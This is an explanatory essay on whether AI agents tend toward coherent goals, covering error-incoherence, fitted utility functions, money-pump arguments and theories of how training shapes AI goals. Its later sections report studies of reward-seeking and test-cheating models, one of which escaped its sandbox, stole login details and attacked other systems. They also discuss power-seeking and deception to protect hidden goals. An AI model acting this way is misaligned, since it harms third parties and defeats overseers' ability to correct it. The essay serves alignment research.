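To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues sorted the general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate on every group of questions. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions. It stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

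These opposite trends could arise simply because larger models know more. Suppose a small model answers each of nine easy questions correctly 80% of the time and always misses a tenth, while a larger model always gets the nine right but also misses the tenth. Error-incoherence falls from 0.51 for the small model to 0 for the larger one. Now suppose that on ten hard questions the small model is always wrong and the larger one answers each correctly half the time. Error-incoherence then rises from 0 to 0.5. The larger model is more accurate on both sets, but its errors are more consistent than the small model's on the easy questions and less consistent on the hard ones.

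Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that takes small steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The largest had about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers concluded that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

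Critics reply that the small networks got stuck because they couldn't follow the path, so their bias reflects a lack of skill rather than a wrong objective. The networks also always took the same step from the same position, so the variance in this experiment measures differences between 4,096 starting points rather than between repeated attempts.

Ensembling, here the averaging of several attempts by one model, makes errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. For the model that answers 0 and 1 equally often, averaging four answers would lower error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2, and averaging 32 would lower it to 0.03. The average of 32 answers would almost always be close to 0.5, which is still wrong. Ensembling is often impractical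 for agents that act in the world, because they can't undo an action and try again.

### What critics say about error-incoherence

The measure is relative, so it doesn't show how often a model fails. In the table, the model that is right 99% of the time has the highest error-incoherence, and the one that is always wrong has the lowest. Critics object to calling the first model incoherent, since most people would consider it more dependable.

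Variation can also be part of a good strategy. An equilibrium player in rock, paper, scissors chooses each action a third of the time. If a researcher called one action "correct" and marked each of her choices right or wrong, she would appear to be wrong two-thirds of the time, and a third of that error would count as variance, even though she plays perfectly.

The finding about longer reasoning may also have a simpler explanation. Suppose the obvious answer to a question takes two lines to justify, while each of the other answers takes a page. Then nearly all short attempts will give the obvious answer, and long ones will be spread over the rest, even if the model has no tendency to become confused. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for its difficulty but doesn't rule out this explanation.

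Another criticism is that the measure combines several kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read hours earlier, fail to look up a fact it needed, or badly resolve a conflict between two instructions. One critic proposed repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision. If the error disappears, the agent had probably lost track of the instruction, and its aims may not have been at fault.

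Hägele and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They can measure bias only where there is a definite right answer, which excludes most open-ended goals. They didn't investigate why longer attempts vary more. They believe the training objectives for their tasks matched what people wanted, and expect consistent errors to matter more where the objectives are wrong. In a blog post revised after the criticism, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The abstract in the ICLR conference's listing of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the word "incoherence", which the current version of the paper replaces with the narrower "error-incoherence".

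The measure still has some bearing on goals. A competent agent with a stable but wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, so a failure that disappears on the next attempt was probably not caused by such a goal. But this inference covers only observed failures. A model could make varied mistakes on science questions and still pursue a consistent aim in situations the tests did not include.

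### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences instead of errors and found that larger models were more coherent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them by replying with only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

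They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Because a model may choose differently on different attempts, they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time.

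The fitted functions predicted choices better as models grew. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

Larger models also followed expected utility more closely when outcomes were uncertain. For example, the utility of a 50% chance of $100 should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. The trend held even when models had to work out the probabilities themselves. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations.

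Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

### Do the preferences depend on how one asks?

The order of the options affected some choices. When a model had no strong preference, it often chose the same letter whichever outcome the letter stood for. GPT-4o tended to choose A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to pick one option, and report that it becomes rarer in larger models.

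This interpretation is hard to test with the utility fit alone, because the method averages a model's choices over the two orders in which each pair of outcomes is presented. If a model always picks the option labeled A, each outcome gets a score of 50%. The utility function then assigns both outcomes equal utility, and the averaged data hide the model's inconsistency. A good fit therefore shows that the averaged choices are consistent, but not that a model would choose the same outcome in both orders.

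GPT-4o and a smaller version of it ranked outcomes similarly when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them, added typos or placed them after long records of software work. However, the task itself stayed the same, since the models still only had to state which outcome they preferred.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They compared these choices with the ones the models made without a writing task. The models could reason briefly before choosing. With 50 outcomes, each model made 122,500 choices.

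The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in different contexts. Models ranked saving a life above receiving money, for example, and receiving money above being in debt. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The exchange rates, which compare the values a model assigns to two outcomes, also shifted. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest.

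| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 44% | 1.69 times |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 60% | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 70% | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 times |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was also the most sensitive to context. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

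Five models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can have a consistent ranking within each context without having the same ranking in all of them. In a separate test of how the 70-billion-parameter Llama model ranked countries, context significantly changed 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question significantly changed 10%.

Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted. A journalist might choose different examples for a newspaper than for a school essay without changing her values. Whichever changed, an exchange rate from one context is a poor guide to a model's choices in another.

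Models can also be inconsistent when they judge somebody else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate in numbers how much a person would value various items. If a model estimates that someone would pay 12 dollars for a mug and 5 for a pen, it should also estimate that she would need 7 dollars to swap the mug for the pen. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. Mazeika's test could miss this kind of inconsistency, because a model can rank the mug above the pen every time and still give inconsistent values.

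### Longer and longer tasks

The clearest trend is in persistence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR's report of November 20, 2026, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. According to the report, time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

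Suppose, as a simple model, that an agent has the same small chance of making a task-ruining mistake in each minute's worth of human work. To finish half of all one-hour tasks, it can make such a mistake about once every 87 minutes. To finish half of all 27-hour tasks, it can make one only about once every 2,300 minutes. The agent can make many more mistakes if it notices and fixes them, which is easier in software because it can run its program and see whether it works.

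This progress is compatible with the finding that errors vary more on longer tasks. The time horizon measures how often models succeed, while error-incoherence describes the failures that remain, so two models can have the same METR time horizon but different error-incoherence. If one model has a 50% chance of success on every 27-hour task, its error-incoherence is 0.5. If another always succeeds at half of these tasks and always fails at the rest, its error-incoherence is 0.

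Some critics of the hot mess conjecture think persistence is the kind of coherence that matters most, since an agent that can't stick to a plan can't do much good or harm. AI companies train their models directly to persist, because customers want agents that finish long jobs. But an agent that works for 27 hours on a task somebody gave it may have no aim that carries over to the next task.

### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

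If a model had one goal across tasks, its stated preferences should influence its behaviour even when nobody is asking about them. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards testing this with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But they were still answering questions about their preferences.

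Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The functions predicted 94.4% of choices that hadn't been used to fit them, so by this standard the models' preferences were highly consistent.

The models then wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Other language models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

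| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work when asked and that the judges could notice the difference. In the last comparison, the models wrote worse entries when the promised outcome was one that developers had probably trained them to avoid supporting.

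The models therefore responded to appeals for effort, to their assigned role and to obviously harmful purposes, but not to the ranking that predicted their choices well. This looks more like the behavior of a heuristic agent, which uses different rules in different situations, than that of an agent that applies one utility function to everything. Alternatively, the models may have cared about the outcomes but not believed that a sponsor would fund them.

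## Must a highly capable agent act as if it maximised expected utility?

According to a well-known argument in AI safety, AI systems should behave less like heuristic agents as they become more capable, because an agent whose choices don't fit a single utility function loses things it values. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, gave an early version of the argument. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) and other essays. It has three steps:

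1. A series of trades can lead any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility to a sure loss.
2. Highly capable agents avoid sure losses.
3. Highly capable agents will therefore act as if they maximised expected utility.

The conclusion is about behaviour, not about what happens inside the agent, so even the driver's rule of thumb during the roadworks would satisfy it.

### A money pump with three goods

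Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It will pay a fee of 1 dollar for any swap it likes. A trader makes three offers:

| Offer | Agent holds afterwards | Dollars left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | 10 |
| Banana for the apple | Banana | 9 |
| Carrot for the banana | Carrot | 8 |
| Apple for the carrot | Apple | 7 |

The agent has the same apple as before and 3 dollars less, and the trader can start again. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits these choices. If we measure utility in dollars, the agent accepts all three swaps only if

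$$u(\text{banana}) - u(\text{apple}) > 1, \quad u(\text{carrot}) - u(\text{banana}) > 1, \quad u(\text{apple}) - u(\text{carrot}) > 1$$

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 > 3, which is impossible.

An agent that looks ahead can escape this pump. Suppose it knows all three offers and that the trader will leave as soon as it refuses one. It can predict that it would accept the last offer, so taking the carrot would leave it with an apple and 7 dollars. It would rather have the banana and 9 dollars, so it refuses the carrot. It has then paid 1 dollar for something it prefers to its apple, which is not a loss. Philosophers have therefore designed pumps that work even on agents that know every offer in advance. Johan Gustafsson sets out many of them in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

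### Which axioms can a money pump defend?

Philosophers usually write von Neumann and Morgenstern's three conditions as four axioms, splitting the first into completeness and transitivity. An agent's preferences fit expected utility only if they satisfy all four. In the table, A ≽ B means the agent considers A at least as good as B, and A ≻ B means it strictly prefers A to B. The probabilities *p* and *q* lie strictly between 0 and 1.

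| Axiom | Requirement | Can a money pump defend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A, for any A and B | Disputed |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Yes, if preferences are complete |
| Independence | If A ≻ B, then *p*A + (1−*p*)C ≻ *p*B + (1−*p*)C for any C and *p* | Yes, under similar assumptions |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then *p*A + (1−*p*)C ≻ B ≻ *q*A + (1−*q*)C for some *p* and *q* | No |

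The fruit example shows only that cycles of strict preference are costly. Transitivity also covers cases where the agent is indifferent, and Gustafsson's money-pump argument for those cases assumes completeness.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, another essay by Yudkowsky, describes a money pump against agents that violate independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Each gamble in the second pair is equivalent to a 10% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair and a 90% chance of getting nothing, so independence requires the same choice in both pairs.

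Suppose a switch determines which gamble a person gets, and it starts at "1 million". She pays a cent to move it to "5 million". Someone then rolls a ten-sided die, and she gets nothing unless it shows a 9. If it does, the switch decides between a certain million and a 90% chance of 5 million. She prefers the certain million, so she pays another cent to move the switch back. Whatever the die shows, she ends up a cent or two poorer than if she had left the switch alone.

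She could avoid the loss by deciding beforehand to leave the switch at "5 million", but after a 9 she would have to act against her preference at that point. The pump also assumes that she accepts the stated probabilities. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* compares this to finance, where a trade that makes money only if a statistical model is correct isn't true arbitrage.

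According to the philosopher Adam Bales in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. Suppose an agent prefers 2 dollars to 1 dollar and 1 dollar to death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get 2 dollars instead of 1. It will then pay a cent to avoid a 10% risk of death, a 0.1% risk or a one-in-a-billion risk. Each time, the agent gets a reduction in risk that it values more than the cent, even if paying may look foolish.

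### Options that an agent doesn't rank

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) attacks the first step of the argument more directly by examining the theorems that AI safety researchers cite to support it. Losses don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The complete class theorem, also often cited, does concern strategies that lose needlessly, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

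Completeness rules out preferential gaps, Thornley's term for cases where an agent lacks a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. An agent can have such gaps even though it always has to choose something. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give her one.

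A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering her the album for the egg and a dollar, and then offering the egg back for the album. Her preferences allow her to accept both offers, which would cost her a dollar, but don't require her to. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

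Thornley shows that this rule protects an agent against every money pump for completeness. It also never makes the agent act against a preference, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can plan backwards from the last one. The rule would also stop the fruit trader's victim at the banana, but the victim would have to refuse a carrot it prefers.

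A commenter replied with a short proof that if an agent has a price for every possible swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof. But the commenter acknowledged that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences, and that having no cycles isn't enough for expected utility maximisation.

Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour. His view gets some support from the fact that an agent following Thornley's rule can look like a maximiser. After the woman takes the album and refuses the egg, an observer can describe both choices with a utility function that ranks the album higher. But the observer can pick this function only after the woman has chosen, because she might just as well have kept the egg and the dollar, and then a different function would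 have fitted.

Some researchers want AI systems to have incomplete preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent locally but don't fit any overall utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects to the data developers use to align models, because people who provide it must always prefer one answer to another and can't report that two answers are incomparable. (Mazeika and colleagues imposed the same restriction on the models they tested.)

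### Does every agent maximise something?

Bales also argues that we could predict nothing from the conclusion even if it were true, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The agent that paid 3 dollars to get its apple back may prefer a banana at noon to an apple at noon, a carrot at one o'clock to a banana at one, and an apple at two to a carrot at two. If so, its preferences aren't circular, and it got what it wanted each time.

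The trick works for any agent if utilities can depend on the whole history of what it does. Let *h*\* be the agent's actual history and define

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Everything the agent does then maximises *u*. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when applied to histories. This also undermines the money pump argument, because an agent that wanted exactly the trades it made lost nothing.

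The argument therefore needs a limit on what utilities can depend on, and a non-arbitrary one is hard to find. Another commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers three. The first is that utility functions must be simple, but human values are complicated. The second is that they must depend only on the state of the world, but people care about history and would prevent past suffering if they could. The third is that they must be comprehensible to humans, but an AI that had worked out the values of an octopus could meet that condition and still be very alien.

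### Spending a budget without waste

Yudkowsky's best reply to this objection, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, starts from scarce resources. A hospital administrator has 100 million dollars and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend 1 million dollars on a liver transplant that saves one life, or 100,000 dollars on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved 30.

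If no such rearrangement can save more lives, his choices must fit a single price per life. For example, he might accept every option that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life and reject every option that costs more. Large options can break this pattern, since he can't buy something that costs more than he has left. He doesn't need to have a price in mind, and may find the idea offensive. He only has to keep moving money between options until doing so can't save more lives.

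The same reasoning works for someone with several aims. Suppose Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she is 3 apples worse off, however much she values oranges.

These examples avoid the triviality objection because they specify in advance what counts as success, so nobody can excuse the administrator's waste by supposing that he wanted that exact list of purchases. But the conclusion applies only to an agent that already wants certain results and has a budget for them. It doesn't show that a capable agent must have such aims.

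High capability also doesn't require an agent to make the same trade-offs everywhere. An AI system could spend a hospital's budget at one price per life saved and a road agency's at another, because each client chose its own price. Someone who controlled both budgets could save more lives by moving money between them, but if the system isn't allowed to do that, it isn't wasting either client's money.

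### Pressure from competition, training and self-revision

The second step of the argument also needs support, since capable agents might tolerate some losses. Omohundro argues that adversaries benefit from finding irrational behaviour, which pushes their victims to become more rational, and that competition between species has a similar effect. These pressures affect only the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, but an AI that can rewrite itself could look for every possible weakness and fix those worth the effort.

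The Arbital essay argues that training also pushes agents towards coherence. Programmers don't want an AI to spend 150 dollars on taxis between three cities and end up where it started, so training that rewards good results would discourage such trips. The essay predicts that people won't be able to foresee any large inconsistency in a highly optimised agent, because the agent could find and remove any flaw simple enough for them to spot. It doesn't predict perfect coherence, which would take too much computation. It also concedes some exceptions, since an agent might keep harmless inconsistencies, and developers might build a powerful system from fixed algorithms and prevent it from modifying itself.

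Bales doubts that these pressures lead all the way to expected utility. Many company boards face fierce competition, yet they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. Companies keep majority voting anyway, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other advantages. In biology, maximising fitness can require intransitive choices, according to a 2007 study by Houston and colleagues that Gigerenzer cites.

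Satisfying the axioms also takes effort. Gigerenzer calculates that comparing every pair of the roughly one billion websites that existed in 2016 would take on the order of 10¹⁸ comparisons. Developers could often put the same effort to better use, for example by teaching an AI more about the markets it trades in.

Self-revision has a less obvious drawback. Suppose the agent with circular tastes in fruit builds a successor without them. It has to drop one of its three preferences. If it drops its preference for apples over carrots, the successor will rank carrots above bananas and bananas above apples, so it will pay to swap an apple for a carrot. The original agent prefers apples to carrots, so it would judge that the successor is paying to make things worse.

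An agent that wants to stop losing money also has simpler options than becoming a maximiser. It could follow Thornley's rule, refuse to deal with the same trader twice, or reject any offer that would return it to an earlier position with less money. Each of these heuristics ends the repeated losses without giving the agent a utility function, so pressure to avoid losses is not the same as pressure to maximise expected utility.

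Bales still thinks the argument is informative. Competition and training will probably push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often face and where exploitation is a real danger. AI Impacts' *Agency* similarly concludes that anything with preferences probably faces some pressure towards coherence. Bales adds that to make useful predictions, researchers also need evidence about which utility functions an AI is likely to have. That evidence may be more informative than the theorem.

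### Does inconsistency cost anything in practice?

If violating the axioms harmed people, psychologists should have found examples. Gigerenzer describes a literature search that he and two colleagues published in 2016. They found more than 100 studies of intransitive choices, none of which showed a person becoming a money pump. They also found over 1,000 articles on preference reversals, in which people's preference between two options changes with how a researcher asks. Only four of these tested whether the reversals left people worse off. In a separate study from 2011, people who violated expected utility theory earned more money than those who followed it.

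Gigerenzer concludes that heuristics can serve people well even when they violate the axioms. He also warns that a lack of evidence that violations cause harm doesn't show they are harmless. The literature search found only four studies that had looked for such harm, and in those, preference reversals largely disappeared once people faced arbitrage or financial feedback. This fits his view that lasting losses are rare, but it also fits Omohundro's view that exploitation makes agents more consistent.

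Economists can calculate how much money a trader could make from an inconsistent shopper. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a shopper spends 11 dollars on one basket of goods when a second basket would have cost 8. Later, at different prices, she spends 9 dollars on the second basket when the first would have cost 7. A trader could buy each basket when it was cheap and sell it to her when it was expensive, making 5 dollars, a quarter of the 20 she spent.

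Real shoppers rarely meet such a trader, because he would need to know their preferences and control what they are offered. AI agents that buy and sell for users could be easier targets. An opponent can question another copy of the same model thousands of times to find its inconsistencies. An agent that starts each conversation without memory can't tell when it is repeating a cycle of trades or follow Thornley's rule. A person would gain little from exploiting a 10-cent inconsistency once, but a program that exploited it 10,000 times a day would make 1,000 dollars. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' preferences depend on how the options are presented. It warns that if a model's choices form a cycle, the other party to a deal can systematically take money from the user.

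Consistent agents can also lose as a group. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, distinguish strategies that expose one player to arbitrage from those that expose only the players together. Suppose one copy of a model will sell a mug for two pens, while another copy, in a different context, will pay four pens for a mug. Each copy's preferences may be consistent, but a trader who buys from the first and sells to the second gains two pens every time. Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates shifted between writing tasks, which suggests that this could happen.

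The evidence from human experiments therefore can't safely be applied to agents with skilled opponents. But such opponents can exploit an agent without a money pump. Bales points out that swindlers usually rely on false information, and skilled investors on knowing more than the other side. If a rock, paper, scissors player is sure that her opponent will choose rock, she maximises expected utility by choosing paper. If he in fact always chooses scissors, she loses every round and would do better to choose at random.

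A company whose AI agent trades against skilled opponents has good reason to fix inconsistencies that those opponents can exploit repeatedly for money. It could give all copies of the agent the same price list, a shared record of past trades and a spending limit. These measures would make the agent's trading more consistent without giving it a goal outside its trading.

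## What would each answer mean for the goals of AI systems?

Training could also give AI systems goals that go beyond the tasks people set them, but researchers disagree about what kind. Some expect a single fixed goal. Others expect many separate drives, a human-like character, or a set of rules that the system merges into one principle as it thinks about them.

These theories often agree about familiar tasks and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Suppose a company trains a coding agent by rewarding it whenever its programs pass a set of tests, and tells it not to trick them. The agent later gets a task with a faulty test that no correct program can pass, so it can either report the fault or trick the test.

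### A single stable goal

If training has given the agent one goal, it will do whatever serves that goal, which may have nothing to do with programming. It may report the fault only because it expects someone to check. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable agent would also seek these. It would keep the same goal in unfamiliar situations, though its methods would change.

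In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that training could produce such a goal by accident, or developers could create it on purpose because customers want agents that work towards results over months or years. He takes the second possibility more seriously, but notes that a customer who wants profits in ten years isn't asking for a system that tries to control the whole future. Different copies would also receive different instructions.

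This theory would gain support if a system pursued the same aim in unrelated tasks, or used deception to protect it. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. If the theory is right, developers need to look for hidden goals and get the goal right before the system can resist correction.

Reward itself is an obvious candidate for the goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for it in work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards some feature *f* of a program, such as a compact way of writing loops, while the developer prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use the feature:

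$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here *G* is the grader's preference and *D* is the developer's. If the first copy writes compact loops 80% of the time and the second does so 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that always writes compact loops out of habit has a gap of zero. The test can therefore distinguish a model that pursues reward from one that follows a narrow rule that earned reward in the past, such as skipping difficult tests.

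Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. Whether a late version broke a promise to a supervisor depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

But an AI system can strongly desire reward without having a single stable goal. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Anthropic model on 80 sets of tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole login details and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. Where there was no clear grader, it seemed well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or gain reward beyond the task at hand, though they warn that ordinary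 behavioural tests barely revealed anything wrong with it.

### Many drives that different situations trigger

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, first as an account of human values. A shard is a learned drive that becomes active in situations like those in which it earned reward. In their example, a baby happens to taste some juice, and the reward strengthens whatever the baby was just doing, such as reaching for the juice it saw. Later the child learns to walk to the fridge or ask a parent. These habits grow into a drive that favours any plan likely to lead to juice, so the child ends up wanting juice rather than reward.

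On this theory, the failing test triggers the coding agent's drive to make tests pass, and the rule against cheating triggers its drive to follow instructions. The agent acts on whichever drive is stronger at that moment, so how recently it read the rule may matter. In an unfamiliar situation, familiar cues will trigger some drives, and others will stay inactive.

We would therefore expect a network's behaviour to change with cues that are irrelevant to any single goal, and expect researchers to find drives inside it that they can alter separately. In 2023, Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by changing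 them.

A language model can also behave well in one setting and badly in another. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Further training on human feedback made it seem aligned in chat, but it was still misaligned when programming.

The growing grader gap in o3 is hard to explain with the simplest version of shard theory, which predicts that agents will want the things that led to reward rather than reward itself. Proponents could explain the gap by adding a drive to please graders that is active only when the model thinks a grader is present. This drive would also explain the model that cheated for graders but otherwise behaved well. But the theory is hard to refute if its proponents can add a drive for each new result.

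Shard theory suggests that developers should choose carefully what they reward and in which situations. For example, an agent that should stop when a task is impossible needs to practise stopping in settings like those it will work in.

### A character selected by training

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out Anthropic's version of an older idea. A language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to model the people and fictional characters in it. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. On this view, you can predict how a training example will affect the model by asking what sort of person would give the answer in the example.

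This can explain why narrow training sometimes changes a model's whole character. Researchers found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is honest and 1% sure that it is malicious. An honest programmer slips a security hole into 1% of programs, and a malicious one into half of them. If the user asks for insecure code, both almost always provide it. These are the probabilities that the Assistant is malicious:

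| Insecure programs in training | Nobody asked for them | The user asked for them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 34% | 1% |
| 2 | 96% | 1% |

The last column shows how inoculation prompting works. Developers change the training prompt to request the bad behaviour, so the behaviour becomes weak evidence about the Assistant's character. In experiments, models trained this way on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned.

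The coding agent with the faulty test would act as its character would. A conscientious programmer would report the fault, but the agent might cheat if its surroundings suggested a less conscientious character. Its failures should resemble those of humans or come from fiction. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, the model completed it by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Besides inoculation prompting, the theory supports adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data and searching the model's activations for traits such as deceit.

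Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains, and they think it is too strong to say that all later training works like Bayesian updating. They also report an odd result in which the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. In that text, a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, a probability puzzle for heads and a plan to poison a city's water for tails. Asked to continue the user's text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The version without later training typically gave both about equal probability.

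A model could also switch between characters in a way that serves an aim none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give such aims more opportunity to develop. However, they didn't find the theory less useful during 2025, when the amount of reinforcement learning grew substantially.

### Rules that merge through reflection

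A system could begin with many drives and end up with one goal. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a process he called value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler one. For example, a person who believes in keeping promises and helping friends may decide that both matter because they make people happier. If she adopts happiness as her only principle, she may start breaking promises.

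The coding agent might notice that passing tests and following instructions both please whoever grades its work, or that both help the user. Either principle fits its past behaviour, but the first may lead it to cheat on the faulty test and the second to report the fault. Until it reflects, it would behave as shard theory predicts. Afterwards, it would apply the principle it had settled on in situations that none of its old rules covered.

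The evidence to look for is a model whose judgments become more consistent after long reflection and stay consistent. Most current systems can't change their own weights, so the conclusions they reach would have to be saved in notes or passed on through training data that one model writes for the next. Developers worried about models revising their values this way would explain the reasons for rules, test models after long reflection on their values, and restrict the changes that systems make to themselves or their successors.

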